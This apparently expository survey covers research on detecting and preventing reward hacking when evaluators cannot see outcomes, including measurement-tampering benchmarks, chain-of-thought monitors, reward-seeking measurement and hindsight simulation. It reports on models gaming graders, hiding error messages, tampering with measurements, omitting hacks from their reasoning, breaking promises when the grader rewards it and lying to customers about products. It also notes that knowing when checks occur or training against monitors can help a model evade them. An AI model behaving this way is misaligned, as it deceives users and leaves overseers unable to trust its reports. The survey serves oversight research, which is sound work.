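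A supervisor who adopts the method also has to accept lower ratings. In the last setting of the table, the quiet installation is worth 2 on average, but the distrustful user would rate it −0.25, lower than the 0.5 they would give an agent that skipped NumPy. Anyone who judged the new training method by approval would conclude that it had failed.

### When the belief model is slightly wrong

Nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in B lead to small errors in the inferred return G̃, provided that the true beliefs leave no ambiguity. The errors in B must have a size of at most ρ, with ρ sufficiently small, and the algorithm must choose the return whose predicted ratings come closest to the real ones. Then

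‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where the bars measure size and Q is a number that depends on the evaluator's beliefs. The bound also limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one.

How well the true goal can be recovered depends on Q, which can be large when the evaluator's beliefs barely distinguish between hidden outcomes. Suppose the website's owner also sees a graph of the server's load, which can be smooth or jagged after either outcome. A jagged graph leaves their belief in a repair at 50%, and a smooth one raises it to 60%. They rate the two cases at 4 and 4.4, and an algorithm that knows their beliefs can use these ratings to recover the true values, 6 for a repair and 2 for the other outcome. If the algorithm mistakes the 60% for 55%, it infers 8 and 0, which doubles the gap between the outcomes. The same five-point error does far less harm when the evidence changes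 the owner's belief more. If the smooth graph had raised the belief to 90% and the algorithm had mistaken it for 85%, it would have inferred about 6.3 and 1.7.

The algorithm can't learn the owner's beliefs from the ratings alone. A rating of 4 fits an owner who thinks a repair is 50% likely and values the outcomes at 6 and 2. It also fits one who thinks a repair is 25% likely and values them at 10 and 2. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and add that people in a complex environment don't form beliefs about every state of the world. A user who reads a log with thousands of lines has an impression of whether the job went well, but doesn't assign a probability to each sequence of machine states that could have produced the log.

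### From sequences of events to features

Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of *features*, the properties of a trajectory that a person cares about, such as whether a program has a security hole. Each trajectory has each feature to some degree. Its true return is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by how much the evaluator likes the feature. The evaluator's rating is the same sum, but uses the degrees they believe are present.

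One of their examples concerns stories for a child called Alice. They assume that children care about four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice gives a score of 1 to a story with one unit each of non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. The only values that fit both scores are 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. A story that combines a moral lesson with rule-breaking gets −3, and one that combines a moral lesson with scariness gets 0, so rule-breaking is worth −2 and scariness 1. These four ratings are enough to predict Alice's opinion of any story whose features the algorithm can measure.

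The method can even use ratings from an evaluator who makes mistakes. Suppose someone rates four pieces of code and notices no security holes, although one piece has one. These ratings don't show what the evaluator thinks of security holes, so a reward that favours them fits as well as one that penalises them. Suppose the evaluator then rates a fifth piece and does notice a hole. This piece can match the one whose hole they missed on all four relevant features. The difference between the two ratings then shows how much the evaluator dislikes security holes, and the algorithm can apply that penalty to both pieces. To do this, the algorithm needs data on which hole the evaluator noticed.

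For features, the ambiguity is Λ(ker E ∩ V), where E turns a set of likes and dislikes into ratings, Λ turns it into true returns, and V contains the sets that the supervisor considers possible. It contains every change in the true return that can result when likes and dislikes change within V but all ratings stay the same. A smaller V can make up for missing ratings. For example, if the supervisor knows that a child's liking for scariness is always exactly the opposite of their liking for moral lessons, Alice needs to rate only three of the four stories.

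Nobody has a complete list of the features a person uses, but Lang and Forré show that a substitute for the real belief model can be good enough. The substitute must *cover* the real model, meaning that it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings the real model allows. If it also leaves no ambiguity, the algorithm can use it to recover the true return. A richer substitute is more likely to cover the real model, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity, so it tends to need more varied ratings.

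Lang and Forré propose building the substitute from a large AI model, because simple linear calculations on such a model's internal activity can often read out human concepts. When the evaluator can't see some of the facts, the reward model would learn from the ratings using only what the evaluator saw, and would receive full trajectories afterwards. This is a small change to ordinary RLHF as Lang and colleagues model it, where the reward model receives the full trajectory from the start and so learns to attach ratings to facts the evaluator never knew. When evaluators see the facts but misunderstand them, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this part as speculative and ran no experiments on any of it.

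The theory also makes strong assumptions about people. Their values must add up feature by feature, so that a security hole in a hobby project counts as much as one in a bank's software unless "bank software with a hole" is a feature of its own. In general, they must also notice every kind of flaw at least some of the time. If every evaluator always misses one kind of security hole, modelling their beliefs can't reveal how they would have judged it. Lang and Forré also have no counterpart yet to the earlier robustness theorem, so it isn't clear what happens when a substitute covers the real belief model only approximately.

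### Paying to see the reward

A supervisor can also use extra resources to get a better view some of the time. *Monitored Markov decision processes* are a mathematical model of this choice. A Markov decision process is the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning problem in terms of situations, actions and rewards. The monitored version adds a *monitor*, which controls whether the agent sees each reward. Rewards count towards the agent's total even when the agent can't see them, just as an employee's work keeps its value when the manager leaves the room. Looking may carry a penalty, which the model subtracts from the total. In this model, full observation only informs the agent. Whether the prospect of a check also deters misreporting is a separate question.

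*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses an example to show why learning in this setting is difficult. An agent stands in a corridor near a small coin on the left, with a large coin at the far right end. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which incurs a penalty. Once it knows the values, the best policy is to fetch the large coin without pushing the button.

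Many learning algorithms explore optimistically, which means they assume any untried action has a high reward, try it, and lower their estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. This fails in the corridor because an agent that picks up a coin without pushing the button doesn't observe the reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate. Its estimates for both coins stay high, the small coin is nearer, and the button seems only to cost money, so the agent collects the small coin forever. To learn what the coins are worth, it would have to push the button even though doing so looks like a pure loss.

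Parisi and colleagues separate exploration from the pursuit of reward. Their algorithm counts how often the agent has tried each action in each situation, and occasionally sends it to try the combination it has tried least, regardless of the expected reward. It does this less often over time. The algorithm eventually learns the best policy if the agent can reach every situation, if every reward is visible under some circumstances, and if the monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing.

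The evaluators in Lang and colleagues' model violate the truthfulness condition. The website's owner gives the fast page a 4 instead of leaving it unrated, and that rating is wrong in either case. To use these methods, a supervisor would need evaluators to recognize when they can't tell and to say so every time.

### Rewards that nobody can ever see

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because no supervisor ever works at night. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst case, that any such reward is the lowest possible. In their illustration, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it will never be able to see, which might be a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. After trying left often enough to conclude that the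 result will stay hidden, the agent settles for the gold, even if the treasure is on the left.

A similar rule could help with the ambiguity. If the website's owner knows that no outcome is worth more than 10, either hidden outcome could be worth as little as −2, so a cautious agent would call the specialist, which is certain to be worth 7. Lang and colleagues recommend research on algorithms that act conservatively in this way, but they don't test one. But a cautious agent also avoids useful work that nobody can check, which may be much of the work a company would want to delegate.

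Pessimism that starts too early can also stop the agent from discovering rewards that are hard, but possible, to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, the agent earns an artificial bonus for seeing a reward for the first time, and the bonus shrinks as attempts fail. In the other, it pursues the real goal and assumes the worst about any reward it still hasn't seen.

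They prove the first bound on how long learning takes in monitored problems. With high probability, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best worst-case policy on all but about

|S| · |A| · H / (ε³ (1 − γ)⁵ ρ)

steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. |S| and |A| are the numbers of situations and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode, γ is the discount factor, and ρ now stands for the smallest chance, above zero, of seeing a reward. If checks reveal the reward 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is 20 times as large. Kazemipour and colleagues show for a simpler problem that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence on ρ.

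In tests on 48 small benchmark problems, the algorithm did better than Parisi and colleagues' earlier one on 43 and about equally well on the other five. On a task where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, giving the agent an accurate description of the monitor in advance reduced the number of steps it needed by 30% on average. Telling an agent when and where checks happen may therefore speed up honest learning, but it would also help an agent that had learned to misbehave when unchecked.

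### Extending what the checks reveal

These guarantees assume that each situation is learned separately, so observing the reward in one room doesn't help predict the reward in the next. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, used neural networks to apply what was learned in one situation to others. Their simulated robot receives a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for watering a wet one. In the first experiment, it sees these rewards only if it asks for monitoring, which reduces its total reward by 0.2 per step. The researchers trained a network to predict rewards from the monitored steps and used its predictions for the unmonitored ones. The robot learned to water the plants and soon stopped asking for monitoring.

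Two simpler approaches did worse. When the researchers counted unseen rewards as zero, the robot asked for monitoring all the time, since watering then seemed to earn a reward only when monitored. When they discarded the unmonitored steps, it asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A company that trains an agent only on reviewed jobs is doing something close to the second approach.

In another experiment, the robot could see rewards only in the left half of a room. Formally, this problem has no solution, because the robot's observations can't rule out that watering plants in the right half is harmful. The network treated plants in both halves alike, and the robot tended both halves almost equally well. The researchers then added cacti to the right half, where watering them reduced the reward by 1. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, even though the two looked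 different in its observations.

As a remedy, the researchers trained 500 reward networks and chose a policy by its results under the more pessimistic ones. With the most cautious setting, the robot watered one type of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as before, without neglecting the ordinary plants. But in this experiment the monitored half already contained cacti, so the networks had learned that watering some plants is a mistake. Mohammedalamen and Bowling don't report whether caution would have saved the cacti in the original room, where the robot had never seen a plant that shouldn't be watered.

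### A few full evaluations or many partial ones

If a full evaluation costs ten times as much as a quick look, a supervisor has to decide how to divide the budget between them. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) measured this trade-off on simple yes-or-no questions about texts. They priced a correct answer at $1 and an unreliable one, produced by a small language model, at $0.10. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on the unreliable answers and then on the correct ones, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

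| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of unreliable answers in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only unreliable answers worked best on very small budgets, because a few correct answers couldn't teach the model the task. A mixture worked best on medium budgets, and unreliable answers were useless on large ones. At $257, nine out of ten answers in the best mix were unreliable, but the correct ones cost so much more that they took up about half the budget. Buying those correct answers for the questions the model was least sure about raised accuracy to 79%, but doing this made no difference at the other budgets.

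Larger models needed fewer correct examples. On a test of general knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they brought out most of it in the 70-billion-parameter version. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, but it suggests that a small number of careful evaluations may bring out much of the knowledge in the much larger models of 2026.

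Lang and colleagues mention such mixtures as an alternative to modelling beliefs, but the experiment probably understates how much full evaluations matter under partial observability. A small model's errors vary from question to question, so a larger model can learn the general pattern in spite of them. But the website owner makes the same error every time, so a thousand more ratings of fast pages will contain it too. One full inspection of a repaired site would show that a repair is worth 6. If the algorithm knows the owner's beliefs, it can then infer from the average of 4 that switching off the checks is worth 2. A more complicated job may have dozens of such unknowns, and each inspection can settle at most one. The supervisor also has to pick runs that differ in what they hide, which is hard when they all look the same from outside.

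## How can a faulty reward be detected when outcomes are hidden?

Runs that look the same to an evaluator may still leave different clues, such as two measurements that disagree or a remark in the agent's written reasoning. A supervisor can use these to decide which runs to inspect. The clues can't depend on knowing the outcome, which rules out some standard methods. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors and tests them on video games, simulated robots and similar tasks. Two of them check whether the reward and the true objective diverge, but that comparison requires knowing the outcome. The other four look for signs such as sudden jumps in reward, impossible scores or odd sequences of actions. An agent that hides error messages may show none of these signs, because it never scores higher than an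 honest agent with better luck.

### Measurements that may have been tampered with

When supervisors can't see an outcome directly, they can measure it in several ways. *Measurement tampering* is when an AI system manipulates those measurements to indicate success when there is none. In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets for testing ways to detect it (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*).

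Each dataset has a *trusted set* of simple cases, where the measurements always match the truth, and a larger *untrusted set*, where they sometimes don't. This split imitates the situation of a supervisor who understood what a system was doing early in training but no longer does. If all the measurements are positive, the case is either a *real positive*, with a good outcome, or a *fake positive*, with a bad one. A detector has to tell real positives from fake ones without learning the truth about any untrusted case.

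| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | Example of a fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault | Shine, hardness and a printed list of contents | A robber leaves a rock as hard as a diamond, and altered code falsifies the other two readings |
| Stories | An AI in a story reaches a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank, an analysis of transactions | The AI forges the website and the transactions |
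| Text | A text meets a certain condition | Three features that an editing step adds if it does | A different condition adds similar features |
| Programs | A function is correct | Results of 5 to 10 tests | The function passes every test but fails on other inputs |

Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then examined the models' internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes this activity as input. Their most successful technique uses failed tampering. If the vault's shine and hardness readings are positive but the printed list contains no diamond, something may have interfered with those two readings. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such mixed cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. The probe can recognise successful tampering if the model's internal activity is similar to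 its activity during failed tampering.

This probe did best on the stories and clearly beat simple methods on the texts, though it was far from perfect on both. On the vault, four techniques beat the simple methods, but the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. No technique beat the simple methods on programs, the dataset most like ordinary AI work, partly because the models could barely predict the test results.

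The technique needs at least two measurements that can disagree. The website's owner doesn't have these, because the owner sees only fast pages. The technique also needs some attempts at tampering to fail. Roger and colleagues note that the texts and programs lack cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence. Their data were also fixed, so nothing in them had learned to avoid a detector. An agent that loses reward whenever its measurements disagree might learn to falsify all of them or none.

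### Does the model know what happened?

The vault comes from a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally when people can't see enough to check its answers. Tampering is a natural example, because a system that fakes a measurement may well represent internally that the measurement is fake. The Redwood researchers guessed in *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, a post about their datasets, that measurement tampering was the most important and tractable kind of ELK problem.

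Simply training the model to answer questions may not work. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the two strategies that the 2021 report contrasted. A *direct translator* reports what the model itself represents, while a *human simulator* reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. If people can answer a question correctly, both strategies give the same answer and get the same reward. If tampering has misled the raters, the human simulator gets more. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct feedback can give an agent an incentive to answer honestly under certain circumstances, but someone has to know the correct answers to provide that feedback.

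Reading the answer from the model's internal activity involves a similar ambiguity. If a developer trains a probe only on questions that the model answers truthfully, the correct answer is always the one the model is about to give, so the probe may learn to detect either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a solution, which is to train the probe on questions that the model answers untruthfully, using the correct answers as labels. This only helps a supervisor who has those labels. Other methods use no labels and look for a set of true-or-false judgements that are consistent with each other. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that such a method could instead pick out a feature of the data that is more prominent than truth.

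A supervisor could also check only whether the model is working in its usual way. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the sensors show a diamond, then testing whether the same reason explains a new case. If the camera normally shows a diamond because there is one, a case where it shows one because the image was doctored should stand out, even if nobody has seen that trick before.

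EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried simple versions of this on models built to answer in two different ways. If a question began with "Alice:", the model answered as accurately as it could, and if it began with "Bob:", it used an unreliable rule of thumb. The researchers wanted to recognise the Bob cases without any labelled examples of them. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95, meaning that the detector gave a random Bob case a higher anomaly score than a random Alice case 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But *MAD research update 2* reported much worse results on tasks other than arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B than with Mistral 7B, another small model given the same training. The method worked best where a model's internal activity differed most between Alice and Bob, and this difference was smaller in Llama. A detector that succeeds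 on one model can therefore fail on another, and a supervisor without known examples of bad behaviour could not easily notice.

### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Another model can read it for signs of reward hacking, even when the outcome is hidden. But a model that learns to exploit a faulty reward doesn't necessarily write about it.

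In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models from the same starting point on the same prompts. One model in each pair received the true reward and the other received a misspecified one. The experiments covered three starting models and three tasks.

| Task | What the true reward pays for | What the misspecified reward pays for | Hack rate, true reward | Hack rate, misspecified reward |
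|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Staying within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 0% | 100% |
| Judging | Equal scores for two answers that people liked equally | A higher score for the answer by Gemini than for the one by Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Coding | Passing all the tests | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, received the task's purpose, the prompt and the reasoning, but not the final output, and flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Replacing a weaker monitor with Luna helped somewhat on writing and coding but not on judging, where models rarely mentioned in their reasoning which company's model had written an answer.

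Monitoring might have been poor because the prompts asked for the opposite of what was rewarded. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the writing task without mentioning a word limit. Monitoring remained poor for two of the three models. It improved for the third, which tended to list so many topics in its reasoning that the monitor could predict a long answer.

The researchers identify what the reward encourages and teach the model to say it. They first train a model with the faulty reward and save its outputs and scores at regular intervals. Another model reads the outputs whose scores varied most and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers put each description into an untrained model's prompt and keep the one that raises that model's reward most. They then restart training with this description in half of the prompts. The model is trained on the resulting reasoning as if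 the description had not been there, so that it will mention the real incentive when the prompt doesn't include the description.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of the hacks. It also raised more false alarms on models trained with the true reward, particularly in the judging task. The true reward in that task was described as requiring scores as close as possible to a tie, regardless of quality. The description was accurate, because the task used only answers that people had liked equally, but it sounded like cheating. A score that penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, where 1 is best, rose only from 0.13 to 0.37. A second version, which counts an alarm as correct whenever the model's training reward was faulty, even if that particular output was not a hack, rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

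For a supervisor who can't see outcomes, the description may be more useful than the improved monitor, because it requires only outputs and rewards. If a developer reads that a reward favours answers by Gemini regardless of quality, they can repair the reward directly. But the description can't include facts that are missing from the outputs. If repairing a database and disabling security checks produce the same record, a description based on that record can't distinguish them.

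### Strategies written as instructions

Reinforcement learning stores what a model has learned in billions of numerical parameters. *Prompt optimisation* leaves these unchanged and rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that earn more reward. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, compared the two approaches using faulty rewards. In one setting, the model earned reward for choosing a wrong answer whenever the question hinted at it. In another, it earned reward for agreeing with delusional ideas, but only if the user's history suggested uncritical trust in AI, as with the therapist chatbot that encouraged its gullible users. In the third, the model had to link words through common phrases and list any weaknesses in its answer. The grader marked the answer down for the weaknesses listed, so the model earned more reward by leaving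 them out.

Optimised instructions that produced frequent hacking often described the strategy in detail. Models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning, and usually only in passing. The comparison favours prompts because Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks that a model can carry out without written reasoning, where monitoring a chain of thought is weakest, and because in most runs they told the optimiser to look for hacks. However, they found signs that prompts were easier to monitor even without this request.

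Yan and Hewitt's result helps explain the difference. A trained model can change its output without changing what it writes beforehand, but a rewritten instruction affects the output only if the model can read it and act on it. Hacking that depends on readable instructions is also easier to remove. Biddulph and Carroll had another model delete the hacking instructions and keep the rest. The faulty reward then fell, the true reward rose, and hacking became less frequent. However, the model that deleted the instructions had information about which hack to look for.

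Prompt optimisation also needed fewer attempts at the tasks. Reinforcement learning took roughly 20 to 160 times as many to reach its final performance. A developer could therefore optimise a prompt for a new reward and read the optimised prompt before starting a long training run. The developer would still have to recognise a bad strategy in it. An instruction to agree with trusting users is plainly wrong, but "keep the log free of errors" could pass for good advice.

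Training a model to avoid a monitor's alarms also risks teaching it to evade the monitor. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that such training sometimes also weakens a detector that was not used in the training.

### Testing the evaluator

A supervisor can also look for faults in the ratings themselves. An *evaluator stress test* changes a piece of work in a way whose effect on quality is already known, then checks the new score. The score should stay the same after changes that don't affect quality, such as different formatting, and fall after changes that make the work worse. *RubricRobustness* tests whether scores fall as they should when AI graders use lists of expert criteria. It takes answers that a grader has already scored and reverses the meaning of statements, removes parts or adds irrelevant text.

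In the installation example, a tester could take the log of a failed CUDA installation and delete the error message. The installation is no better, but a user with 50% suspicion would now value the run at −2 instead of −4. The test exposes the flaw without anyone knowing what happened in other runs. Planted defects allow a similar test when an agent reviews files, because the supervisor knows what the agent should find.

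A stress test can find only the weaknesses somebody thinks to test, and it doesn't show whether a policy has exploited them. To find out, the supervisor could check whether the feature that fooled the evaluator became more common during training. For example, a rise in missing error messages would be suspicious if nothing else suggested that installations were succeeding more often. Researchers can practise such investigations on models with known faults. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model that exploits biases in reward models and conceals that it does so.

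### Changing what the model believes about its grader

Even an evaluator who passes every stress test can't tell a model that aims to do what its developers intend from one that aims for a high score, because both behave well as long as good behaviour scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two apart. They define *reward-seeking* as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its *grader*, an automated evaluator, rewards. A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes this from reward hacking. A model might reward hack without reward-seeking if it always skips difficult tests out of habit, with no idea of a grader. A reward-seeker might also behave perfectly because it believes the grader rewards that.

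The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, first had to change what a model believes about a grader's preferences. They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the preferences as facts. Stating the preferences in the prompt is unreliable because capable models may recognise a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user.

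Changing one belief is not enough. If a model learns that graders prefer a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. This happened in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. The final method therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G wants feature f and the developer or user D wants the opposite, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

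grader gap = rate of f when G wants f and D doesn't − rate of f when D wants f and G doesn't

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always follows the grader, and −100 for one that always follows the other party.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the model trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute the failure to weak training of that model.

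They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader over other parties rose during the run, while its preferences between those other parties changed much less. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the job.

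| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would look very honest to a supervisor who tested it only while it believed the grader valued honesty. The result also held in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators. The average grader gap was also larger in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests than in the originals. It rose from 33 points to 86 in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5.

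Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the procedure failed. The o3 result comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. More capable models might also detect changes made to their beliefs.

A large gap shows that the model is likely to follow the reward wherever it departs from what the developers want. It doesn't show that the current reward is faulty, since a reward-seeker can earn full marks under a perfect one. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap during training could be an early sign that the grader has started rewarding something unintended, but they haven't tested this. Measuring the gap also picks up a tendency that reasoning monitors can miss. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic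 finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the reasoning mentioned grading.

### How many alarms are false?

Tests of a detector often use data in which reward hacking is common, but in practice it may be rare, and then most alarms can be false. Shihab and colleagues' detectors flagged 81.7% of the hacks in a test set labelled by experts, and 78.4% of the episodes they flagged were hacks. Suppose that one fifth of the episodes in that set were hacks. The detectors must then have flagged about 5.6% of the honest episodes as well. If h is the share of runs that are hacks, t the share of hacks flagged and f the share of honest runs flagged, the share of alarms that are correct is

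ht / (ht + (1 − h)f)

The table applies the same detectors to 10,000 runs.

| Runs that are hacks | Hacks flagged | Honest runs flagged | Alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,634 | 450 | 22% |
| 5% | 409 | 535 | 57% |
| 1% | 82 | 557 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 562 | 99% |

At a hack rate of 1%, 85% of the alarms would still be false even if the supervisor caught every hack. For half the alarms to be correct, the supervisor would have to cut the share of honest runs it flags from 5.6% to about 0.8%. Requiring a second detector to agree could achieve this if the two made independent mistakes, but two monitors that read the same misleading reasoning will often make the same mistakes.

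The alarms are still useful for choosing what to audit. About one in eight flagged runs will be a hack, compared with one in a hundred runs chosen at random. The total number of alarms could also show that the reward is faulty before anyone knows which runs exploited it. Without any hacking, the detectors would flag about 563 of the 10,000 runs, give or take about 23 by chance. With hacking in 1% of runs, they would flag about 639, too many to explain by chance. But an increase in the false-alarm rate from 5.6% to 6.4% would produce the same total, so the supervisor would need to estimate that rate from thousands of similar runs already known to be free of hacking.

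## Should feedback wait for the outcome or rest on a forecast?

Detectors find a faulty reward only after a policy has begun to exploit it. A supervisor can sometimes remove the incentive to exploit it beforehand by changing when evaluators rate actions. Evaluators who rate an action before they know its consequences have to forecast them, and the system may be able to influence the forecast. If they wait, the system may be able to influence the outcome they see. In 2025, a group at Princeton University proposed showing evaluators an outcome before they rate, while a group at Google DeepMind proposed that ratings should never depend on outcomes.

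### Advice that sounds better than it turns out

The Princeton group's paper, *RLHS*, includes a conversation in which a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Options A and C both have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution is unspecified. The chatbot, which was trained on immediate ratings, can see these details, but the customer can't. It claims that B has 8K resolution, and the customer buys it. Customers who believe such a claim are satisfied until the television arrives.

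In Lang and colleagues' model, evaluators misjudge something that has already happened, such as a failed installation. Here the customer misjudges the future, and the chatbot's own words cause the mistake. The paper calculates the value of a conversation in two ways to separate this effect from the real benefit of advice. Let U be the customer's utility, the discounted sum of rewards from everything that happens after the conversation. Then

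foresight value = average of U according to the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U according to a world model

A chatbot's conversation with a customer affects what the customer buys, whether feedback waits for the outcome or rests on a forecast. When feedback rests on a forecast (the foresight value), the conversation also affects how good the purchase seems, so the chatbot can raise its rating by making a bad purchase look good.

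*Hindsight simulation* trains on the second value. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, the world model generates the outcome, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that outcome. Letting real customers buy the wrong television and waiting for their complaints would be slow, and doing the same with medical or financial advice would be harmful.

The simulation can remove the incentive to mislead even if it is sometimes wrong. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and the simulator gets the resolution wrong 20% of the time regardless of what the chatbot said. Buying C then has an average simulated value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and buying B has −0.6. The errors narrow the gap from 2 to 1.2, but C still scores higher, so the chatbot loses reward by talking the customer into B. The order reverses only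 if the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

The argument requires the simulator's errors to be independent of the advice. The simulator must not take the conversation as input, because the chatbot's false claims could then skew its predictions as well as mislead the customer. Errors that always favour the same product are also a problem. If the simulator always overrates product B, the chatbot gets more reward for steering customers towards B, and a false claim may be the easiest way to do that. *RLHS* concludes that the simulator's inaccuracies give the system no incentive to distort what it tells people, but this is too strong for errors that the system can learn to exploit during training.

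The researchers tested how much a weaker simulator matters. They trained a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, using Llama-3.1-70B as the customer, evaluator and world model, then replaced the world model with the chatbot's own smaller model. They measured true utility as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product they bought lacked the required feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

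| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, large world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, small world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate ratings, the chatbot's customers were almost perfectly satisfied, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The small simulator kept most of the improvement.

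How far the simulation looks ahead also matters. If it stops after N steps and rewards vary by at most D per step, the part it leaves out can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

D · γᴺ⁺¹ / (1 − γ)

With D = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 without hindsight, about 1.1 after 20 steps and about 0.05 after 50. One step is enough to learn a television's resolution. Judging pension advice would need a far longer simulation, and the world model would have to predict each step reasonably well.

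### What 200 shoppers thought afterwards

The researchers also tested two trained chatbots on 200 people, each given a shopping scenario with a required feature. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants decided what to buy, then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product had the feature, everyone gave a second rating, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return their purchase.

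| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. The second rating was more than a point lower than the first for ordinary RLHF and nearly the same for hindsight training.

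The study shows that using simulated outcomes in training can improve the experience of real people, which the tests with simulated customers could not establish. But the purchases were imaginary and participants typically finished in under five minutes, so it doesn't show how people would rate advice after living with its consequences. Hindsight training also helped somewhat outside shopping. On one set of tests for made-up statements, it raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary RLHF lowered it to 0.43.

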